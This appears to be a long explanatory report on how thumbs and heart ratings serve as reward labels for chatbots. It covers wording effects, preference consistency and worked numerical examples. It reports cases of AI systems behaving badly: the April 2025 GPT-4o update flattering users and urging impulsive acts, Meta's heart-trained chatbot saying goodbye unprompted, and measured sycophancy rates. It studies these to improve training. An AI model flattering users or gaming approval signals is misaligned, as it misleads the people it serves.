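In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a closer test of preference, people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

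The overall figure looks close to Converse's 65%, but random choices would have matched less than half the time here, because people could also call the answers about the same, which counted as a mismatch. People saw two answers at once, as in Wu's experiment, and a single answer may be harder to judge consistently.

A preference that varies can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1.

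Pooled ratings can also predict what people will like much later. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on everyone's PRISM ratings and invited 530 of the raters back after two years. These raters preferred it to a generic model in blind conversations, so the ratings must have reflected some lasting preferences. Training on each person's own ratings added little beyond this. But the trained models were wordier and more sycophantic, so a lasting taste for length and flattery may partly explain why raters preferred them.

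Pooling votes works best when people without an opinion vote at random. Suppose answer A gives the wrong diagnosis and answer B the correct one, and 100 people vote on each. In each group, 40 people recognise the correct diagnosis and vote accordingly, and 60 have no opinion. If the 60 vote at random, A gets about 30 thumbs-up and B about 70. But if A's warm tone leads 90% of the undecided to press thumbs up and B's curt tone leads 90% of them to press thumbs down, A gets 54 and B gets 46. A then ranks above B, and collecting more votes would make the developer more confident in that wrong ranking.

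### Which questions get settled judgements

Users are likely to have a settled judgement when an answer fails obviously or when they can check it against something they know. Examples include code that crashes, a reply in the wrong language, and a summary three times the requested length. Users are also likely to have a settled judgement about things they have long-standing preferences on, such as whether they want jokes in a work email.

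Raters' judgements are likely to be less settled when good qualities conflict. One PRISM user asked for a story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on writing a cookbook, and scored it 100 and 50. Judgements are also likely to be less settled for neutral answers on controversial subjects, which can seem either balanced or evasive, and for advice in an area the user doesn't know. Greetings and thanks may give raters nothing to judge.

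A rater may lack a settled judgement even when the question has a correct answer. Another PRISM user gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt. The backup question also has a correct answer, and an experienced programmer would probably reach the same judgement of the two replies every time. A beginner knows much less, and might judge by tone one day and by the amount of work involved the next.

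### A blend of feeling, forecast and habit

The readings need not compete. A single press may combine how the answer felt, how useful the user expects it to be, and a habit of pressing one button more readily than the other. One simple way to write this is

log-odds of a thumbs-up = *h* + *aF* + *bU*

Here *F* is the feeling and *U* is the expected usefulness, and both are negative when unfavourable. The weights *a* and *b* set how much *F* and *U* count, and *h* is the user's habit. Suppose a user is irritated by answer B (*F* = −1) but expects its advice to work (*U* = 2), and has no habit either way (*h* = 0). If the user is just tinkering, feeling might count for more, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2. The log-odds are then −0.4, a 40% chance of a thumbs-up. If an important file is at stake, the weights might both be 0.5, which raises the chance to 62% even though the feeling and the expected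 usefulness haven't changed.

The formula also covers the cases that survey researchers describe. When someone has a non-attitude, *F* and *U* are near zero, so only habit and chance affect the rating. When someone constructs a preference, the weights shift with whatever stands out. People who understand "helpful" differently each have stable weights, but the weights differ from person to person.

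A developer cannot tell from votes alone how much weight raters give to tone and correctness, because many combinations of weights produce the same share of thumbs-up. Researchers could estimate the weights by collecting ratings of answers that are warm or curt and right or wrong, on both casual and high-stakes questions.

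## How the wording of the question changes the rating

A developer who cannot tell how much weight users give to feeling and how much to expected usefulness could ask them to judge only one. The user who finds answer B rude but expects its advice to work would say no to "Did you enjoy reading this?" and yes to "Do you expect this to work?" Companies rarely ask such specific questions. Most chatbots show two thumbs with a word or two attached, and the words differ between products.

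### The labels on the buttons

In both Gemini and ChatGPT, the thumbs stand for "Good response" and "Bad response". "Good" can cover correctness, tone, safety and anything else a user cares about. Google advises users to select a reason as well, because this helps the company understand the rating. Its example is a response marked bad because it is unsafe or offensive. Without the reason, Google couldn't distinguish that rating from one given for a wrong date.

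Users may press thumbs down in ChatGPT for reasons other than the quality of the answer. According to OpenAI, users report a safety or legal concern about a message by tapping thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Someone could get the answer they wanted and still report it because it reveals a stranger's address. Some users have also pressed thumbs down by accident and found it hard to undo.

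Claude's thumbs-up button is labeled "Give positive feedback", according to *How to give positive feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a guide from Guideflow, a company that makes software walkthroughs. Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai* shows that a thumbs-down opens a form with the question "What was unsatisfying about this response". But in its advice on incorrect or misleading answers, Anthropic tells users to press thumbs down if a response was "unhelpful". An answer can be unsatisfying and still be helpful. For example, a user may dislike the tone of B but fix the script by following it. Users also see the form only after pressing the button, so its wording can't influence their first vote.

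Amazon's chatbot for businesses records each vote as a judgement of usefulness. AWS's developer documentation for *MessageUsefulnessFeedback* lists two possible values, USEFUL and NOT_USEFUL. The optional reasons include "factually correct", "complete", "not concise" and "helpful", which means nearly the same as "useful". The system stores these values, but the user may see different words or none. If someone presses an unlabelled thumbs-up because they like an answer's cheerful tone, the database still records that they found it useful.

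Other companies define the vote in places where few users will look. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guide for interface designers, describes the thumbs as a way to say whether a response was helpful. Unity, which makes software for building games, labels the buttons in its AI assistant "Good Response" and "Bad Response", but its *Provide feedback* explains that they mark an answer as helpful or unhelpful. Even users who find these definitions may take "helpful" to mean different things.

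Users of Meta's assistant can respond to a message with a heart. About 0.1% of messages get one, often in chats about bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing, and often as a warm end to a conversation. Han and colleagues chose the heart as a training signal partly because it is unambiguously positive, though it is less clear what the user loved. They warn that a model trained to predict hearts mainly captures positive tone.

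Hearts and thumbs-up were also related to longer-term use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who liked the chatbot from the start may both give more hearts and come back more often, so neither figure shows that the answers they marked were useful.

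Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?". Anthropic's *Data usage* calls this a "simple product satisfaction metric", distinguishes it from thumbs feedback and rules out using the responses for training. The question covers a whole session, which may include both an answer that fixed a bug and an answer that introduced one.

Researchers also mix utility and satisfaction. Nam and colleagues describe the thumbs in Google's coding chat as a way for users to rate an answer's utility, and in the next sentence call them a direct signal of satisfaction.

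### Satisfaction and usefulness in web search

Search engine researchers have measured satisfaction and usefulness separately for years. Dewan, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, used three sets of search logs in which people rated each page they opened for usefulness, from 0 to 3. The same people rated their satisfaction with each query and with the whole task, from 1 to 5. These ratings can easily differ. Someone may open four useless pages, find the answer on the fifth and be satisfied with the search. Another person may find a useful page but be dissatisfied because finding it took half an hour.

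Dewan and colleagues had language models predict the usefulness ratings from different kinds of information. In one test, which used logs from 50 people, they always gave Llama 3.3 70B the queries and page summaries. When they added only the satisfaction ratings, its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the users' own usefulness ratings. When they instead added relevance scores for each page and records of the user's behaviour, such as time spent on the page, the correlation was 0.35. With all of this information, it was 0.41. They conclude that satisfaction adds some information but does not reliably predict usefulness on its own.

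This test probably makes the two ratings look more different than they would be for a chatbot. People opened about two pages per query but gave only one satisfaction rating for the whole query, which cannot show which page was more useful. A chatbot usually gives one answer per request, so the rating usually applies to a single answer. The language model may also have used the satisfaction ratings poorly.

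A 2016 laboratory study by Jiaxin Mao and colleagues, which supplied one of the three sets of logs, suggests that usefulness and satisfaction are distinct but related. Users' satisfaction with a search matched their own ratings of the pages' usefulness more closely than it matched outside judges' ratings of the pages' relevance. Outside judges also have trouble judging usefulness for someone else. In the study's data, their usefulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with the searchers' own. Users therefore have information about usefulness that hired raters lack, and a developer who asks only about satisfaction gets that information mixed with the users' patience and expectations.

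### Three questions about paths on a map

The search studies used different scales for different things. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to show people the same options and change only the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with a simple driving game. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing 1 point for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gaining 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths with the same starting square and number of moves.

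The researchers wanted people's choices to match the formula a training program assumes. They considered three formulas, which define a good path differently. *V*(*s*) is the best average score the vehicle can still get from situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average score if it makes move *a* and then drives perfectly.

- The *partial return* is the sum of the points on the path, Σ *r*.
- The *regret* is the amount lost through bad moves, Σ [*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)], summed over the moves.
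- The *change in expected return* is Σ *r* + *V*(end) − *V*(start), which counts the points on the path and how good a position the vehicle ends up in.

As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the first path is 1/(1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is the first path's value minus the second's. For regret, where less is better, *x* is the second path's regret minus the first's.

Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. On the first path, the vehicle drives three squares away from the goal and picks up a coin. On the second, it drives three squares towards the goal. The partial returns are −2 and −3, so the first formula gives the coin path a 73% chance of being preferred. But the coin path ends eight moves from the goal, where the vehicle can score at most 42 more, for a total of 40. Its regret is 45 − 40 = 5, while the other path's is 0, so the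 regret formula gives the coin path a chance of less than 1%.

Regret and change in expected return always lead to the same predictions on a map without chance events, but they differ once luck is involved. In a second version of the game, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel at random. Suppose entering is the best move, with an average score of 30, and the vehicle is equally likely to come out where it can score 45 or where it can score 15. The regret is 0 either way because the decision was right, but the change in expected return is +15 after good luck and −15 after bad luck.

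In each version, one group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?". The other groups saw a question that the researchers had written to favour one of the formulas. Each group had nine people in the version without tunnels and ten in the version with them. The table compares the other groups with the neutral group.

| Version | Question | Intended formula | Shift towards that formula | Rewards learned from the choices |
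|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tunnels | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but significant | Better |
| No tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant | Better |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | Not significant | Better |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant | Better only with more data |

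Only one of the four questions clearly worked as intended. The question about which path people would prefer to start with was meant to make them consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted their choices towards the regret formula, which ignores luck. The question that mentioned decision-making was meant to have that effect, but it produced no significant shift.

The researchers had a program estimate the point values from each group's choices, using the intended formula. The program then worked out the best way to drive according to these estimates, and the researchers counted how often this driving was nearly perfect under the real rules. They compared the resulting curves by eye, without a significance test. Three of the new questions produced nearly perfect driving more often than the neutral question did, including two that had not significantly shifted people's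 choices towards the intended formula.

The groups were small, and the tests treated judgements as independent even though many came from the same person, so one or two unusual people could have produced a significant result. Stronger interventions had clearer effects. When the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret, or trained ten people per group to calculate it, choices shifted significantly towards both formulas. However, people who learned to calculate regret in one game did not do so in another, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

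The neutral question may also have left little room for improvement, because people who were asked only which path they preferred already tended to follow the regret formula more closely than partial return. Without any prompting, they were judging both how well the vehicle drove and how many points it collected.

These results carry over only partly to chatbots. Participants in the game all had the same goal, knew what each event was worth, and compared two paths after seeing where each led. Chatbot users have their own goals and often can't tell what an answer is worth. They rate a single answer, and the user reading answer A can't see the failed backup that follows. The formulas also differ only when there are several steps to judge. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most training of language models treats an answer as a single step, which removes the difference.

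Advice can be sensible even if it doesn't solve the problem. On another computer, B's suggestion to check the folders might be the right first step for that error message even though every folder turns out to be readable. A rater should then answer yes if asked whether the advice was sensible, but no if asked whether it fixed the script.

### Asking what people would choose

Some researchers ask people what they would choose instead of asking them to describe a quality. In 2019, Margaret Li, Jason Weston and Stephen Roller published ACUTE-Eval, a method in which judges read two chatbot conversations side by side and pick one of the speakers. The researchers tested several phrasings for each quality and kept those on which the judges agreed most. For engagement, they tried asking which speaker was more engaging or more captivating, but settled on "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long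 conversation?". They wrote separate questions about which speaker seemed more human, more interesting or more knowledgeable.

When judges agree more often, a researcher needs fewer of them to get a clear result, but their agreement does not show that the question measures the right thing. Judges might agree that they would rather have a long conversation with the wittier speaker, even if the other one gives better directions. A developer who wanted useful answers would then have consistent ratings that do not measure usefulness.

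In the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university teams, people who had talked to a competing chatbot through an Alexa device rated from one to five how they felt about speaking with it again. This question about future use suits a chatbot that people talk to for fun better than it suits the backup script, since a user whose problem is solved has no wish to discuss it again. The question also covers a whole conversation and combines a feeling with a possible future choice, so a low score could mean that the chat was unpleasant or that one chat was enough.

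In 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones published surveys in which they tested whether people answer a question about choice the same way as a question about happiness. About 2,700 people read descriptions of two options and said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and the second paid $140,000 and allowed 6.

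People's answers about what they would choose and what would make them happier agreed 83% of the time on average. The disagreements followed patterns, whereas careless mistakes should have gone in both directions about equally often. In the choice between jobs, more people said they would take the higher salary than said it would make them happier. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped explain what they said they would choose, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

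The choices were hypothetical, and a job matters much more than a chatbot's answer. Still, the surveys show that the same person can correctly give different answers to two reasonable questions about the same options. A student might say that blunt comments on an essay made them miserable and that they want the same kind of comments next time. The student could sincerely give a thumbs-down for how the comments felt or a thumbs-up for wanting more of them.

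### Immediate appeal and long-term help in chatbot advice

Two recent studies made similar comparisons with advice from chatbots. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and collected replies from people and language models. Raters who worked in jobs such as teaching, coaching and counselling ranked four replies to each post twice, without knowing who or what had written each one. They first ranked the replies by which was "the most effective overall", then by long-term benefit, imagining that the poster had followed the advice for several months.

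In the first experiment, 161 raters compared two human comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both models beat the human comments when the question was about overall effectiveness, and by a wider margin when it was about long-term benefit. The two models did about equally well on overall effectiveness. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

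A second experiment, with 49 raters, compared four edited replies. Human comments polished by a language model ranked first on overall effectiveness but third on long-term benefit. GPT-4o replies polished the same way rose from second to first. With so few raters, chance may explain part of this reversal. The two questions were fairly similar, since the first already mentioned effectiveness. A question about which reply was more pleasant to read might have changed the order more.

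Raters in both experiments also scored each reply on whether they would seek advice from its author again, a question much like the Alexa Prize one. In the first experiment, they scored the language models' replies above the human comments on this item, as they did on clarity, supportiveness and likely effectiveness. When one reply is better in most respects, the wording of the question may have little effect on the rating.

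Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, found a clearer effect of wording. They took a small language model that mostly reassured people and trained a version that was more willing to challenge them. Another model rated how much the replies to posts asking for personal advice validated the person's feelings, and the score fell from 4.36 to 3.57 out of 5 after the training. Then 159 people with experience of giving advice ranked replies from the original model, this version and two others, once by what the person asking would want now and once by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting.

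Raters placed the more challenging version above the original 49.5% of the time on the first question, practically a tie, and 56.3% of the time on the second. The same people ranked the same replies for both questions, so the difference of 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0) comes from the question. A developer who asked only what people would want now would see no reason to prefer the more challenging version.

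However, the second question may have nudged the raters towards the more challenging reply by mentioning that the better reply might be less comforting. The raters were also judging advice to strangers, and nobody knows whether that advice would have helped. Although they favoured the more challenging version when asked about long-term help, they also rated it slightly higher for potential harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale.

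In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, wording made almost no difference. They trained three models to imitate human replies from Reddit, and the models' replies were often cynical or encouraged bad ideas. The 178 raters ranked these replies above the original model's only 23% to 25% of the time when judging what the person would want now, and 25% to 26% of the time when judging long-term help. Together, the experiments suggest that wording matters most when a reply is better in one way and worse in another, as with A and B.

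Specific questions may also be easier to interpret than general ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people in the PRISM dataset said they wanted from a chatbot with the answers they scored highly. It reports that their general priorities had almost no average relationship with the text features chosen to represent the same qualities, but that what they said about length did help predict how much length affected their scores. A developer who wants to know whether answers are too long should probably ask about length, because a user's general opinion of an answer may depend on many other things.

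### Questions for the backup script

A more precise question can direct a user's attention, but it can't supply information the user lacks. Users who are asked "Was this answer helpful?" before they have tried the advice can only predict the result or say how they feel about the answer. To learn about results, a developer has to ask later, when many users will have left.

An early question can still be useful if it is about something the user already knows. The table lists eight possible questions about answers A and B, with the quantity each is about and what the user could know when answering.

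| Question | When the chatbot asks | Quantity | What the user can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How did you feel while reading this?" | Right after reading | Remembered feeling | Whether they felt relief at A or irritation at B, although the last lines may count too much |
| "Are you satisfied with this answer?" | Right after reading | Satisfaction, compared with what they expected | Their present opinion, which may change when the backup runs |
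| "Do you want more answers like this?" | Right after reading | A stated choice | What they would like now, but not that A's confident diagnosis is wrong |
| "Are the instructions clear?" | Right after reading | Clarity | Nearly everything they need, because the instructions are in front of them |
| "Is this a sensible thing to try first?" | Before trying it | Soundness of the advice | A good deal if they have repaired many scripts, and little if they are a beginner |
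| "How likely is this to fix your script?" | Before trying it | Forecast of usefulness | How plausible the advice seems, but not that a folder is locked |
| "Is your script working now?" | The next day | The result | Whether last night's backup ran, but not always why |
| "Did this answer help you fix the script?" | The next day | Hindsight rating of usefulness | Whether the advice worked, but not whether another answer would have been quicker |

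## What follows for reward labels

A reward label is a human judgement that a developer uses as a training target. When the judgement is a thumbs rating, the reward model learns to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up in a given conversation, but not why. A score of 0.8 is correct whether 80% of users give a thumbs-up because they expect the answer to work or because they enjoy its tone. This is harmless if the developer only wants to predict votes, but it matters when the developer trains a chatbot to get them, because anything that makes a thumbs-up more likely then raises the reward.

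### The backup answers under three kinds of label

The formula for a mixed vote added up feeling and expected usefulness. It can include realised usefulness as well. Leaving out the user's habit, it becomes

log-odds of approval = *aF* + *bU* + *cR*

Here *F* is the feeling, *U* the forecast of usefulness, *R* the realised usefulness, and *a*, *b* and *c* are their weights. The numbers that follow are invented. For answer A, warm but wrong, a typical user has *F* = +1 and *U* = +1, while *R* = −1. For answer B, curt but right, *F* = −0.5, *U* = +0.5 and *R* = +1. The user doesn't know *R* before trying the advice, so *c* has to be 0 until then.

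| Label | *a* | *b* | *c* | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating right after reading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Question about future usefulness | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Rating after use | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

For the thumbs rating of A, the log-odds are 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88. For B, they are −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

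Asking about usefulness halves A's lead, from 38 percentage points to 19, but only the outcome puts B ahead. This user both prefers reading A and expects more from it, so A's lead in log-odds, 1.5*a* + 0.5*b*, is positive for any positive weights.

An experienced programmer might instead have *U* = −1 for A and +1 for B. A's lead is then 1.5*a* − 2*b*, and a question that draws attention to usefulness can put B ahead without anyone waiting for the result. So rewording the question helps most when raters already know enough to spot the better answer. If one voter in five is an experienced programmer and everyone uses equal weights, average approval is 0.80 for A and 0.52 for B, so a reward model trained on all the votes still scores A higher.

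Training then enlarges the gap. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour. With the standard penalty, optimal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^((score of A − score of B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out writing each answer half the time. After training on thumbs ratings, it writes A 98% of the time, even though half of the users would have approved of B. Training on the question about future usefulness results in A 87% of the time, and training on ratings given after use results in A about once in 2,000 times.

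### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of thumbs data causing problems in training is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

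OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May described how this could happen. The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

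When a developer adds two rewards together, one of them can lose its influence on the ranking even though its scores stay the same. Suppose the primary reward gives answer A 0.3 and answer B 0.6, and the developer adds their thumbs scores, 0.88 and 0.50, multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0.5, B leads by 0.85 to 0.74. At a weight of 1, A leads by 1.18 to 1.10, because its 0.38 lead on the thumbs score is larger than B's unchanged 0.3 lead on the primary reward.

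OpenAI did not publish its weights, or results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the votes rather than the other changes. It also called its account an early assessment. The update is weak evidence about the size of the effect, though the direction is what one would expect if users vote partly on how an answer feels.

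The episode is more informative about testing. Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual test with a small group of users, who seemed to like the update. But a model trained partly to win thumbs-up should win them in a test whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it required before a launch tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

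The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would bring the label closer to a hindsight rating, but users can stay satisfied because they still believe something false, as with the Claude users who kept approving of conversations that had misled them.

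### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions, unlike OpenAI's account, compares versions that differ only in the weight on user feedback. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 on one for safety, both trained on annotators' pairwise comparisons. The weight on a third model, which predicts hearts, was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Meta then assigned each user at random to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

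| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training increased the share of answers that got a heart, as intended, but the gains are small in absolute terms because only about one answer in a thousand gets one. The aggressive version's 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million answers. The moderate version's 9.7% increase means about 97 more, with a 95% interval from 7 to 187. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is greater and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance. The aggressive version's gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

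Answers changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This would be a loss for someone with a failing backup script, since a good helper might begin by asking which folders are on the list.

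The goodbyes show how a reward model can turn users' rating habits into a fault in the chatbot. People often give a heart as they leave, so in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the aggressive version began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it wished them a good day and said goodbye after each message. Users had liked a friendly ending to a finished conversation, but the reward model could not distinguish a sign that a conversation had gone well from something that made it go well.

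The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though Han and colleagues saw that users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. A user who can't check the facts gives the same heart to a true answer and a convincing false one, so the labels contain little information for telling them apart.

The researchers justify hearts partly by their link with retention. Each additional ten percentage points in the share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds of staying. They controlled for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but not for how much a person liked chatbots to begin with. The experiment could have tested the link by comparing how many users of each version came back, but the published results cover hearts instead, and the researchers list training for retention itself as future work.

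A reward model trained on thumbs or hearts learns from single answers to different prompts, which ought to be harder than learning from pairs. To measure the difference, Han and colleagues took a public set of pairwise comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The annotators had seen both answers, so the test doesn't capture what happens when users have no second answer to compare and choose when to vote. Still, the result suggests that the up-or-down format loses little accuracy by itself, and that the problem is what leads people to press.

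### A preference model that gave no protection

If thumbs ratings push a chatbot towards pleasing answers, another reward signal might counteract them. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude got more thumbs-up than average. They tested whether a standard preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, also favours answers of that kind.

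Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance because the user asked the chatbot to make a moral judgement for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 conversations that most reliably drew such replies from a smaller model told to give them. Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer was disempowering. An answer counted as disempowering if it told the user what to think, but not if it referred them back to their own values.

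The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, which selects the answer that the preference model scores highest out of *N*. A larger *N* simulates stronger training. If 40% of the answers are disempowering and the scores are unrelated to this, the selected answer is disempowering 40% of the time for any *N*. The rate would fall to 0.4^*N* (2.6% for *N* = 4) if disempowering answers always scored lowest, and rise to 1 − 0.6^*N* (87% for *N* = 4) if they always scored highest.

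Sharma and colleagues compared a real preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, with two artificial ones that behaved in these extreme ways. With the real model, the rate of disempowering answers changed little as *N* grew. So the model had little preference for or against such answers, whereas thumbs voters apparently favoured them. If a developer added a thumbs reward to a signal like this one, even a small weight could decide between a disempowering answer and a more careful one, because the main signal would score the two about equally on this point.

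That last step is an inference, since the researchers did not train on thumbs ratings. Their prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult. The judging was also noisy, and some answers that gave the same advice got different verdicts only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such random errors could hide a weak preference in either direction.

### What developers say about thumbs data in 2026

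Nie and colleagues, on Meta's team for chat characters, give the most detailed account. Their model for predicting thumbs-up largely agreed with their main reward model, which they had trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. They still concluded, for four reasons, that models of user signals are unsuitable for direct use as a reward in reinforcement learning.

- Users tend not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but do give one to the concrete answer that comes later. The model therefore prefers a long answer to a question that would have made the answer better.
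- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative votes differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict votes well by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
- A user who is already pleased or annoyed by earlier turns carries that mood into the vote, and the model gives those turns too much weight.

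The first and last of these problems concern which answers deserve credit for a rating. The interface attaches a thumbs rating to one answer, but the user's approval may have built up over ten. The other two problems arise from who votes and when. All four would remain even if every user were honest and well informed.

Meta still uses the votes. It adds predicted thumbs-up as a score in rejection sampling, where the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if it is good enough. The votes then help choose among answers the chatbot already writes, so training has fewer chances to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

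Nie and colleagues became cautious after version 12 of their chatbot failed. The reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, active users engaged 2.9% less than before. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Those win rates came from models of annotators' preferences, so the danger of over-optimizing against a reward model isn't limited to thumbs ratings. The whole project aimed to increase engagement, and its live tests can't show whether users were better off.

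Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, states that chats users report through the thumbs and feedback buttons may be used in training. This leaves open whether the vote serves as a reward label. A developer could also use such a chat as an example of a mistake to correct, which would need no assumption about what the vote measures.

Anthropic also measures sycophancy directly. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users are poorly placed to report sycophancy because they may not recognise that they have been flattered.

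OpenAI is putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when there is good reason to, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian press article published by PCWPlus in October 2026. That goal will be hard to reach by counting thumbs votes. When Naveed and Fain gave a chatbot a persona that challenged people's errors, people rated it lower than the more agreeable personas.

### Better questions and more of them

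The easiest remedy is to change the words on the button, which a developer can do in an afternoon. The experiments on advice and on driving games suggest that this sometimes shifts judgements by a useful amount. But new wording can't give users information they lack, and in the invented example even a user who ignored tone would choose A. Votes on "Do you expect this to work?" also can't be compared with years of votes on "Good response".

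Asking several questions lets the developer see where approval comes from. If users rated pleasantness and expected usefulness separately, the developer would learn that pleasantness contributes 1.5 of A's lead of 2 in log-odds and expected usefulness contributes 0.5. They could then train a reward model for each and choose the weights openly, much as Meta did with helpfulness, safety and hearts. With a single thumbs rating, users set the weights by how they combine the two, and nobody sees what those weights are.

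A form with several questions would probably get fewer responses than a thumbs rating, and from a more unusual group of people. Users of Google's coding chat rated only about 0.6% of answers, even though rating took a single press. Showing each user one of four questions at random would keep the effort the same, but at that rate each question would be answered for only 0.15% of answers. Users may also let one opinion influence all their ratings, so that a likeable answer gets high marks for usefulness too.

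Hired annotators can fill out longer forms. Nie and colleagues always ask theirs whether a reply wrongly refuses a request and whether it repeats a stock phrase. These questions work because annotators can answer them by reading. But an annotator knows no more than the user about whether, for example, a folder is locked, and usually knows less about what the user was trying to do.

### Waiting for the outcome

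In the example, only a rating after use puts B first. To collect it, the developer has to reach the user again, perhaps by asking "Is your script working now?" when they next open the chat. Many users will not return, and those whose script still fails have more reason to come back than those whose problem is solved, so both answers could look worse than they are. Waiting for the rating also slows development, and for advice about a career or a marriage the wait might last years. Some users will not want a company to follow up on such matters.

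The scarcity of delayed ratings is also a problem if the developer simply pools them with immediate votes. Immediate votes favour A by 0.38, and delayed ratings, given after use, favour B by 0.76. If delayed ratings make up a share *m* of the labels for each answer, B overtakes A only when 0.76*m* > 0.38(1 − *m*), so *m* must exceed one third. Delayed ratings are unlikely ever to reach that share. For B to overtake A, the developer would have to give each one much more weight than an immediate vote, and a few mistaken or unrepresentative reports could then have a large effect.

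Even with a perfect follow-up rate, these ratings would not equal realised usefulness, because users can be satisfied with advice that works but makes them spend more than necessary, as the simulated customer was with the overpriced dishwasher.

### Simulating the outcome

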